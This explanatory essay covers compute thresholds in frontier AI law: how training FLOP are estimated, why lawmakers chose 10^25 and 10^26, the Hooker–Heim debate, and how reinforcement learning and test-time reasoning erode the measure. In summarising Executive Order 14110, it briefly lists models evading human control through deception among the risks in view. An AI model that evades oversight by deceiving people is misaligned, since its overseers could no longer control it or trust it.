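# Pre-training compute as a trigger for frontier AI rules, and what reinforcement learning and test-time compute did to it

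## What is training compute, and where in a model's life is it spent?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, governments have used this number to decide which models fall under their strictest rules. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and a US executive order of October 2023 set one of 10^26. When officials chose those figures, developers used nearly all of their training compute for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since found large gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, and from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. Whether a count of operations still identifies the most capable models depends on where developers use those operations.

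### Counting operations

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed pattern of calculations that uses them, called the architecture. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters. Computers usually store the parameters as floating-point numbers, a format much like scientific notation. Adding or multiplying two such numbers counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines the term a little more broadly, to include "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers."

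The abbreviation can be confusing because engineers also rate chips in FLOP per second. Training compute is a total, like the miles on an odometer, rather than a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at full speed for a week, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. One such chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 operations, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel for months.

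Chips can also work with shorter, less precise numbers. Each halving of the length typically doubles the speed but doesn't change the total number of operations. The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive arm, counts every operation equally in its guidelines for developers, regardless of precision. That seems a reasonable simplification. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center, reports that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers and the same number of operations.

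### Pre-training, post-training and use

Pre-training comes first and, until recently, used far more compute than the other stages. Developers collect an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually follows more likely next time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta pre-trained its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, on 15.6 trillion tokens. About half of them covered general knowledge, a quarter covered mathematics and reasoning, and the rest were computer code and text in languages other than English. After pre-training, a model has absorbed a great deal about the world but makes a poor assistant, because it continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions.

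Post-training covers all the training after pre-training. Meta's team ran several rounds, training the model to imitate example answers and then to prefer the better answer in a pair. They also taught the model to use tools at this stage, and saw strong improvements in coding and reasoning. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and training favors the ones that score well.

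When people use the model after training, its parameters normally stay fixed, but every answer still takes computation, which engineers call inference compute or test-time compute. The total grows with each request, whereas the compute for a training run is spent only once.

Few companies publish how they divide their computation among these stages. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did so in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pre-training took 2,664,000 chip-hours, further training to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. Pre-training was therefore about 96 percent of the total and post-training about 0.2 percent. These figures exclude DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that learning from example answers used about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, though they had to guess one of the inputs.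 Reinforcement learning has since raised the post-training share well above these levels at some developers.

### The rule of six

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it trained on can roughly estimate its pre-training compute by hand. The method goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and involves counting the arithmetic operations that use each parameter when the model processes one token.

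In the forward pass, the model turns its input into a prediction. Each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the result is added to a running sum. These two operations make 2 FLOP per parameter.

The backward pass works from the error in the prediction back through the model to find out how each parameter should change. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a model for writing code, gives the reason: at every layer the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the calculation can continue to the layer before. That adds 4 FLOP per parameter, for a total of 6. With N parameters and D training tokens, pre-training compute C is therefore

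C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Researchers still use the same convention, as in *Truncate or Not?* (2026), a study of models that run some of their layers repeatedly.

Generating text needs only the forward pass, so each new token takes about 2 × N operations, a third of what each token takes in pre-training. A model therefore has to process three times as many tokens in use as it did in pre-training before using it has taken as much computation as pre-training it.

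The rule leaves out some computation, mainly part of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. This part requires more computation per token as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues could leave it out because their models were wide compared with the length of the passages they processed. The rule becomes less accurate for very long texts.

### Two models on either side of the European line

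Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion of its parameters to process every token. The calculation is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta's report gives the same figure. Erben and colleagues compared this with a more detailed count, which allowed for attention and a small share of very long training texts, and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of 6 or 7 percent.

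Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips and reported about 400 trillion useful operations per second from each, or about 41 percent of the chip's theoretical peak. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 operations take around 67 days, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues describe as usual for leading models.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of its network consists of separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. The model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token. Inactive parameters aren't used in the computation for that token, so the formula should use the active count, as Erben and colleagues recommend. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, also uses active parameters when it compares models. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula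 gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 operations and wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

The table includes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to show how far the field had moved. The GPT-3 figures come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training FLOP | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 | FLOP per generated token |
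|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3% | 0.3% | 3.5 × 10^11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3.3% | 7.4 × 10^10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% | 8.1 × 10^11 |

Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was nearly four times the European threshold and DeepSeek-V3's was a third of it, while both were below 10^26. Yet with less than a tenth of Llama's pre-training compute, DeepSeek-V3 achieved a comparable or better result on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek reported a score of 59.1 for its model, and Meta had reported 51.1 for Llama five months earlier. Some of DeepSeek-V3's advantage may come from post-training on material from another DeepSeek model, one specialized in reasoning, and the 3.3 × 10^24 figure doesn't include the compute used to train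 that other model.

A single answer takes little compute, as the last column shows. A thousand-token reply from Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, and the model would have to produce some 47 billion such replies to use as much compute as its pre-training did.

Regulators accept that these estimates are rough. The European Commission lets developers calculate compute either from the model's architecture, as above, or from the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how fully the run used them, as long as the result is accurate to within 30 percent. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models where both were possible and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference could decide the status of a model just below a threshold, but it matters much less for most comparisons because training compute varies so widely between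 models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It puts the largest training run it lists, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is fifty times the European threshold.

### What scaling laws predict

The case for counting operations rests on scaling laws, the regular patterns researchers have measured in how models improve as they grow. They track improvement by the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell smoothly as parameters, data and compute increased, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters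 lowered the loss by only about 5 percent, and their formula implies a drop of roughly 11 percent for every tenfold increase in compute, if the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more text.

Their advice on that division turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), researchers at DeepMind calculated that Gopher, their 280-billion-parameter model, should have been a quarter of the size and trained on four times as much text for the same compute. They trained a model that way, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher. The basic finding held, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the fall in loss as smooth and predictable. But the correction means that a FLOP count alone can't show how well a developer used the compute.

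A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into a list of things a model can do. Meta's team noted this limitation of existing scaling laws and tried to address it for Llama 3. They related compute to the probability that a model gave to correct test answers, then related that probability to test scores. Using small runs of at most 10^22 FLOP and results from older Llama models, they forecast the big model's score on a set of school science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low. Average scores across many tests also tend to rise with compute, though weakly. According to Erben and colleagues, compute is not a reliable guide to performance on any single task.

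Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly. Heim and Koessler attribute some of this to all-or-nothing scoring, where a model that gets steadily closer to the right answer in arithmetic earns no marks until its answer is exactly right. Scaling laws also have no term for danger, which depends on who uses a model, what they use it for, and how well the rest of society can defend itself.

### What crossing a line means

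A rule's trigger is the fact that brings a model under the rule, such as a training total above 10^25 FLOP, and is separate from the duties the developer must then meet. A developer whose general-purpose model crosses the European threshold has to notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The US order set a higher threshold and required less, mainly that companies tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results.

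Crossing the European compute threshold creates a legal presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities," which the EU AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the developer can contest this presumption. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. It calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities," as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

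Heim and Koessler, who favor compute thresholds, go further and call compute a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with abilities, and abilities with risk, but each correlation is loose, so the one between compute and risk is looser still. They conclude that a threshold should serve only as an initial filter, an easy way to choose which models deserve a closer look, and that tests of the model itself should decide which safeguards it needs. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency screens polluted sites. The agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and does a full study of whether the site is harming anything only if it does.

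## Why did lawmakers choose training compute?

Between October 2023 and January 2025, officials in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento wrote four sets of rules that used training compute to decide which AI models to cover. Only the European set is still in force. The officials worried most about abilities that no model yet had, such as giving an amateur real help in making a biological weapon, and they wanted to hear about a dangerous model before its release. Training compute suited this aim because developers could work it out in advance, and so far it had risen along with ability.

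### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on any "dual-use foundation model" they were developing or intended to develop (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined such a model largely by its abilities. The model had to be broadly trained and general-purpose, with at least tens of billions of parameters. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

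A definition like that is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet, and the order also set numerical thresholds. Until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners also had to report any computing cluster housed in one data center that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. That takes roughly 100,000 H100 chips, about six times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

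The order gives no reason for any of these figures. According to Heim and Koessler, 10^26 was just above the training compute of the most advanced models of the time, whose successors might have abilities that are hard to predict. The threshold was therefore meant to cover no models at first, and as of July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of none that a developer had officially reported as reaching it.

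In July 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker pointed out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded the biological threshold sixfold. Many other models were within a factor of ten of it, and Hooker saw no sign that they were decidedly riskier than earlier models. Because the threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, a developer could keep such data below half of the training material and face only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. Heim and Koessler doubted whether a compute threshold suits specialized biological tools at all. These tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a great many laboratories could cross any useful threshold, and the tools' abilities depend more on data quality.

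President Trump revoked the order on entering office in January 2025, before the reporting system had much to report on.

### The European threshold

The European Parliament and Council adopted the AI Act on June 13, 2024. Like the American order, it uses training compute as a proxy for capability. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model falls into the strictest category, "systemic risk," if suitable tests and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can change this threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and it has since come under pressure to do so.

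Article 51 doesn't explain the choice of 10^25 either, but the models above it give a good idea of its purpose. According to Heim and Koessler, one model available in Europe had officially passed the threshold as of July 2024: Inflection-2, from the startup Inflection. Outside estimates added OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, Inflection-2.5 and possibly a handful more. So the European threshold covered the leading models of the day, while the American one would apply only to the next generation. Heim and Koessler argue that the European threshold should change as the leading models advance, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

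### California's SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, used the same 10^26 threshold as the executive order but attached much heavier duties. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a detailed safety protocol. Developers would also have had to get an outside audit every year and report any safety incident within 72 hours.

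Wiener explained the number more fully than the drafters of the other rules did. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing that April, quotes his reasoning. He argued that the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 operations, and that safety tests suggested they didn't have hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs that substantially larger models might. Developers who went past 10^26 should therefore test for those capabilities before release. This is a good reason to set a threshold somewhere above the models already tested, but it doesn't favor 10^26 over, say, 3 × 10^25. The choice of 10^26 was probably convenient because it was a round number that the federal government already used.

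An early version of the bill also covered any model likely to match the benchmark performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, because Wiener wanted the law to keep up as training became more efficient. The committee's staff found the clause unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. A coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce expected the thresholds to be obsolete within a year. It also objected to judging risk by size, arguing that this would burden responsible developers of large models while missing small models made for malicious use.

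The legislature dropped the performance clause and added a cost test. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill in an online archive of AI laws, shows the final definition. Training a covered model had to both take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the dollar threshold would have changed only with inflation.

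In 2024 the two tests were close together. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, assuming a low rental price of $1.80 per hour for an H100. At the same price, but with the chip speeds that Meta reported for Llama 3.1, the cost is about $125 million. But Heim and Koessler also cite a finding that the number of operations a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every two years, so the cost test would have exempted more and more models above 10^26 operations.

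SB 1047 also had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, defined as any further training of a covered model on new data. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on it would have become the developer of a new covered model. The bill therefore provided for heavy post-training before anyone was known to do it at that scale. For a base model right at the main threshold, 3 × 10^25 operations is 30 percent of the original compute. Fine-tuning at the time usually took around 1 percent, and the largest share Heim and Koessler had found, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14 percent.

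The governor vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a system, for example whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. The bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

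The remark about small models is an objection to compute as a measure, though the message gives no example of a small model that had proved dangerous. The complaint about use is broader, because it would apply equally to a law that selected models by their test results or any other property of the model itself. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and a year later he signed a different law, SB 53.

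### The AI Diffusion Rule

The last of the four rules came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. The AI Diffusion Rule, published in the Federal Register (2025) on January 15, mostly concerned chips, but it also required a license to send the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced AI models abroad. A thief can copy weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly, so BIS wanted companies to store them abroad only under strict security. Foreign customers could still use the models over the internet.

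The control applied to closed models, whose weights are unpublished, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, says BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. The drafters were also aware of later training. A note in the text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, extended the controls on certain weights produced abroad to weights that someone had further trained or modified with post-training techniques.

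The rule never came into use. On May 13, 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, the Commerce Department began rescinding it and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The department had yet to issue a formal notice or a replacement rule.

### The case for compute as a first filter

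For all four rules, lawmakers needed a way to sort models that was quick, hard to dispute and available early. Heim and Koessler argue in detail that training compute meets these criteria better than any existing alternative.

Heim and Koessler argue that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that people rely more heavily on more capable models, so a failure does more damage. But more capable models also tend to be more accurate and robust, which makes some failures rarer. They concede that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

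Compute is also easy to measure as a single number. Benchmarks go out of date as models master them, and they are easier to game than compute. A developer could hold down a model's score on a particular test without making the model much weaker, but training it with less compute and the same methods would weaken it.

As algorithms improve, the same result takes less compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article that Heim co-wrote, cites research finding that better algorithms for language models are worth a doubling of training compute roughly every nine months. If that rate held, a result that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 about two and a half years later. Heim and Koessler regard this as the field's natural progress, not as evasion. That's fair to the developers, but a regulator with a fixed threshold would still miss the model.

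A stronger reason is that companies know roughly how much compute a model will take before they start training it, because large training runs cost millions of dollars and they plan them carefully. A government can therefore ask them to protect a model from theft while it is still being trained. Other possible triggers come later, since tests of dangerous abilities need a model to test and the number of users is unknown until after release.

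Outsiders can also check training compute. Much AI training runs on rented chips, and a cloud company can see how much computation a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or the design of the model. Verifying a claim about a model's abilities may require access to the things a developer wants to keep secret.

Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations implies $7 million for 10^25, more than most university groups and many startups can afford. This protection weakens as better chips make compute cheaper, and a lower threshold will reach small companies sooner.

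Heim and Koessler think that estimates of the risk itself, tests of ability, and "effective compute," which adjusts the count for better algorithms, would all track risk more closely than training compute but are much harder to measure. Because compute is a cruder measure, they advise using it only as a first filter and keeping the duties it triggers light and provisional. A developer above the threshold might have to take some precautions, such as tight security, but should be able to drop them if tests find little danger.

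European law already treats online platforms this way. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the systemic risks it poses, even though having that many users doesn't show that it is harmful. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all. Biased hiring software and copyright infringement do harm whatever the size of the model.

They found both the executive order and the EU AI Act largely consistent with this advice. The order fits it best because it mainly required developers to provide information. SB 1047 used the same compute threshold to impose much heavier requirements, so a mistake about which models to cover would have had more serious consequences.

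### Hooker's critique and the replies

Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, thought even a first filter needed a steadier relationship between compute and risk than researchers had found. Her essay gives many examples of small models beating big ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, as Cohere's Aya 23 8B did BLOOM, which had 176 billion. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Hooker credits cleaner data, training on the outputs of stronger models, and other techniques that add little to the count of training compute.

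These comparisons are based on parameter counts, so they weaken the case for a compute threshold less than they seem to. A small model trained on enough text can use as much compute as a larger one, as DeepMind's Chinchilla did. DeepSeek-V3, which appeared five months after Hooker's essay, supports her case better because it rivaled Llama 3.1 405B with far less pre-training compute.

Hooker's second objection was that nobody can say where a threshold belongs, because researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Regulators would have to examine many harmless models if they set the number too low, and the rule would have no practical effect if they set it too high. She also pointed out that a model with careful safety training can have the same FLOP count as a much more dangerous one with none. And she stressed how much developers can gain after training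 by letting a model reason step by step, sample many answers or look up information. She cites one estimate, that such gains are equivalent to five to twenty times the training compute, and the FLOP count includes none of this.

Some of these objections apply to any compute rule. Even a count of every operation used to train and run a model wouldn't show whether its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. The gains from longer reasoning, however, are a problem only for rules that stop counting when training ends.

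Hooker proposed combining compute with other measures in an index of risk, and replacing fixed thresholds with a percentile so that the rule would always cover the top slice of each year's models. But a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would fall in that slice, so a percentile would lose much of the advantage of knowing the compute early.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant challenges but misjudged the thresholds' purpose and described the existing laws inaccurately. The AI policy publication Transformer published the fullest answer to critics, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, in October 2024, after Newsom's veto. It concedes that small models sometimes beat larger ones but argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute, so a dangerous new ability will probably appear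 in those models first. On this view, regulators can use a threshold just above the current leaders to identify which models to examine, and raise it if tests of the next generation find nothing alarming.

The article also argues that without some threshold, the critics' alternative of measuring danger directly would force a government to require expensive tests of every new model. Many startups couldn't afford the tests, though large companies could, and most of the models tested would be ones that nobody had reason to fear.

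I think it's possible for both sides to be right here, since they are mostly talking about different moments.

A new ability may well appear first in the model trained with the most compute, as Transformer expects, and then spread to models trained with far less, as Hooker's examples suggest. A fixed threshold is suited to catching the first model but poorly suited to catching the later ones. Transformer's article leaves open whether thresholds should rise over time to track the leading models, or fall to cover models that reach the same abilities with less compute.

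### When "training" meant pre-training

None of the four rules set its main threshold in terms of pre-training. They all refer to training in general.

| Rule | How the text describes the count | Threshold in operations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | "trained using a quantity of computing power" | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" | 10^25 | In force |
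| SB 1047 | "trained using a quantity of computing power" | 10^26 and $100 million; for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 and $10 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Operations used to train a closed model | 10^26 | Rescission began May 2025 |

Researchers often used a narrower definition. Heim's law-journal article notes that estimates of "training compute" usually covered only the final pre-training run and left out trial runs and fine-tuning. At the time, a law using either definition would have covered practically the same models. In a 2025 essay, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind put pre-training at 90 to 99 percent of total training compute when the EU AI Act was being drafted. Even at 90 percent, counting all training gives a total only 11 percent higher than counting pre-training alone. That difference is well within the 30 percent error that the European Commission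 now allows, and leading developers were increasing their compute by 11 percent in less than a month.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws described pre-training and that fine-tuning used too little compute to matter. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and counting that compute would have meant reassessing the model's legal status each time. Heim and Koessler knew that post-training could improve a model's abilities far out of proportion to the compute it used, and they advised regulators to allow for this with a safety margin of perhaps a factor of ten. But they didn't expect post-training to let a model skip whole generations of pre-training, and they thought pre-training would lose importance only gradually, if at all.

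OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. By the next month, an article in Transformer was responding to the worry that such models would fall below the thresholds. It suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for answering, or else covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. The article called this last option "a bit of a fudge," and committee staff in Sacramento had found much the same clause too vague in April.

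## How did reinforcement learning become a large part of training?

Until late 2024, reinforcement learning accounted for little of the compute used to train a language model. All of DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only 0.2 percent of the model's training chip-hours. In 2026 the coding company Cursor reported that post-training one of its models had taken more compute than pre-training it. Most of this growth came from one technique, which trains a model on problems whose answers a computer can check.

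Developers had already used reinforcement learning to make models better assistants. People compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict which ones they would prefer, and training pushed the main model toward answers the second model rated highly. When answers can be checked automatically, training doesn't need human judges, so a developer can continue it for much longer.

### Learning from checked attempts

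One of the fullest public accounts of the method comes from DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by giving the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3 problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic. At each training step the model wrote 16 separate attempts, or rollouts, at each of 32 problems. The attempts differed because the software chose each token partly at random.

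A program then scored every attempt by checking final math answers against known solutions and running code against tests. It also gave credit for separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format. The score didn't depend on whether the reasoning was sound.

Next, the software compared each attempt with the average for its group of 16:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

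Here r_i is the score of attempt i, and A_i is its advantage. Suppose a correct attempt scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, and it limits the size of each update. The updated model then writes the next batch of attempts. R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these steps.

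If all 16 attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is why reinforcement learning needs a good pre-trained model to start from. A language model with random parameters would almost never solve anything (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*), so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

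### What a rollout costs

A model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations to generate a token and about 6N more to learn from it, by the same arithmetic as for pre-training. A token that the model both generates and trains on takes about 8N operations, compared with 6N for a token of pre-training text. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the same figures and adds 2N if the developer also runs a reference model, a frozen earlier copy used to limit how much the new one changes. DeepSeek used a reference model, so each token took about 10N operations.

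Developers also use compute on attempts that they never train on. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better results by dropping every problem on which all the attempts scored the same. They also stopped reusing problems that the model already solved at least 90 percent of the time. Generating a token takes 2N operations even if it is later discarded. If a developer generates four attempts for every one it trains on, and uses no reference model, each trained token takes 14N operations, including 6N to generate discarded text.

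Scoring an answer takes hardly any compute when it only means checking a number against a known answer, but judging whether an essay is helpful usually takes another model. DeepSeek's model for scoring helpfulness had the same architecture as the model being trained, so reading an answer took about as much compute per token as writing it. Two developers that used the same total compute may have divided it quite differently. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) separates the compute used for generating attempts, learning from them and scoring them, and recommends that researchers report all three along with the total.

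The same number of chip-hours can also involve different numbers of operations, because generating text keeps chips less busy than pre-training does. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that pre-training achieves 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5 to 20 percent. If reinforcement learning takes half of the chip-hours, it probably accounts for well under half of the operations.

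### What the first reasoning models gained

OpenAI tested o1 on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company's announcement of the model, reports that accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem. GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, solved 12 percent of the 2024 problems on average, and o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each.

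The chart showed compute on a logarithmic scale, but OpenAI left the numbers off that axis. Outsiders could still measure the slope, because equal distances on a logarithmic scale represent equal multiples. A hundredfold increase in training compute raised accuracy from about 33 percent to 66 percent, or about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase.

Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-high, which is o1 set to think for a long time. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on the science test GPQA Diamond and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of a standard mathematics test. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training used less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. Both estimates are informed guesses, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o. The comparison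 also combines the effects of o1's extra training and its longer thinking during the tests.

DeepSeek's results are easier to interpret because the starting model is known. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during reinforcement learning. Its answers grew longer throughout, although nobody had trained it on examples of long reasoning. Words such as "wait," "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Accuracy also jumped after step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

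Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 operations, or one-fifth of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, assuming the model generated about 2 trillion tokens. Details DeepSeek has since published rule out that assumption. With 512 attempts per step, R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts. Even if every attempt had run to the maximum length, the total would have been about 210 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of what Epoch assumed.

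Guo and colleagues report that the run took 101,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, 3.8 percent of the hours that pre-training took. Khatri and colleagues give nearly the same share. If the chips ran at 5 to 20 percent efficiency, as Epoch assumes, the run used between 2 × 10^22 and 7 × 10^22 operations, or about 0.5 to 2 percent of the pre-training total. At a rental price of $2 an hour, it cost about $202,000.

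DeepSeek then used a mixture of reinforcement learning and example answers to train DeepSeek-R1, the model it released to the public. This took another 46,000 chip-hours. The table compares R1 with o1 and with the ordinary assistant version of DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same pre-trained model as R1.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
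| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces, share of human competitors beaten | 58.7% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |

This result is a problem for compute thresholds. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took a third of the operations needed to reach the European threshold of 10^25, and R1's reinforcement learning added at most a few percent to the total. Even if the count included all of the reinforcement learning, R1 would still be far below the threshold, with about the same total as a much weaker model.

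### From a few percent to half

Because reinforcement learning started from such a small base, developers could increase it very quickly. OpenAI said that it trained o3, which followed o1 by about four months, with ten times as much compute. *How far can reasoning models scale*, published by Epoch AI in May 2025, takes this to mean compute for reasoning training alone. OpenAI's chart also includes an early version of o1 that had only a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25 percent on AIME. A model trained with so little compute in total could hardly have reached that score.

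Epoch AI later estimated that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. The estimate is based on only a few models. Growth that fast couldn't last, because once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a company's compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. In May 2025, Epoch expected growth to slow within about a year to around fourfold annually.

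In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that spending $1 million on reinforcement learning instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Epoch estimates that hundreds of millions of dollars would buy about 10^26 operations, enough for reinforcement learning alone to reach the threshold in the former US executive order.

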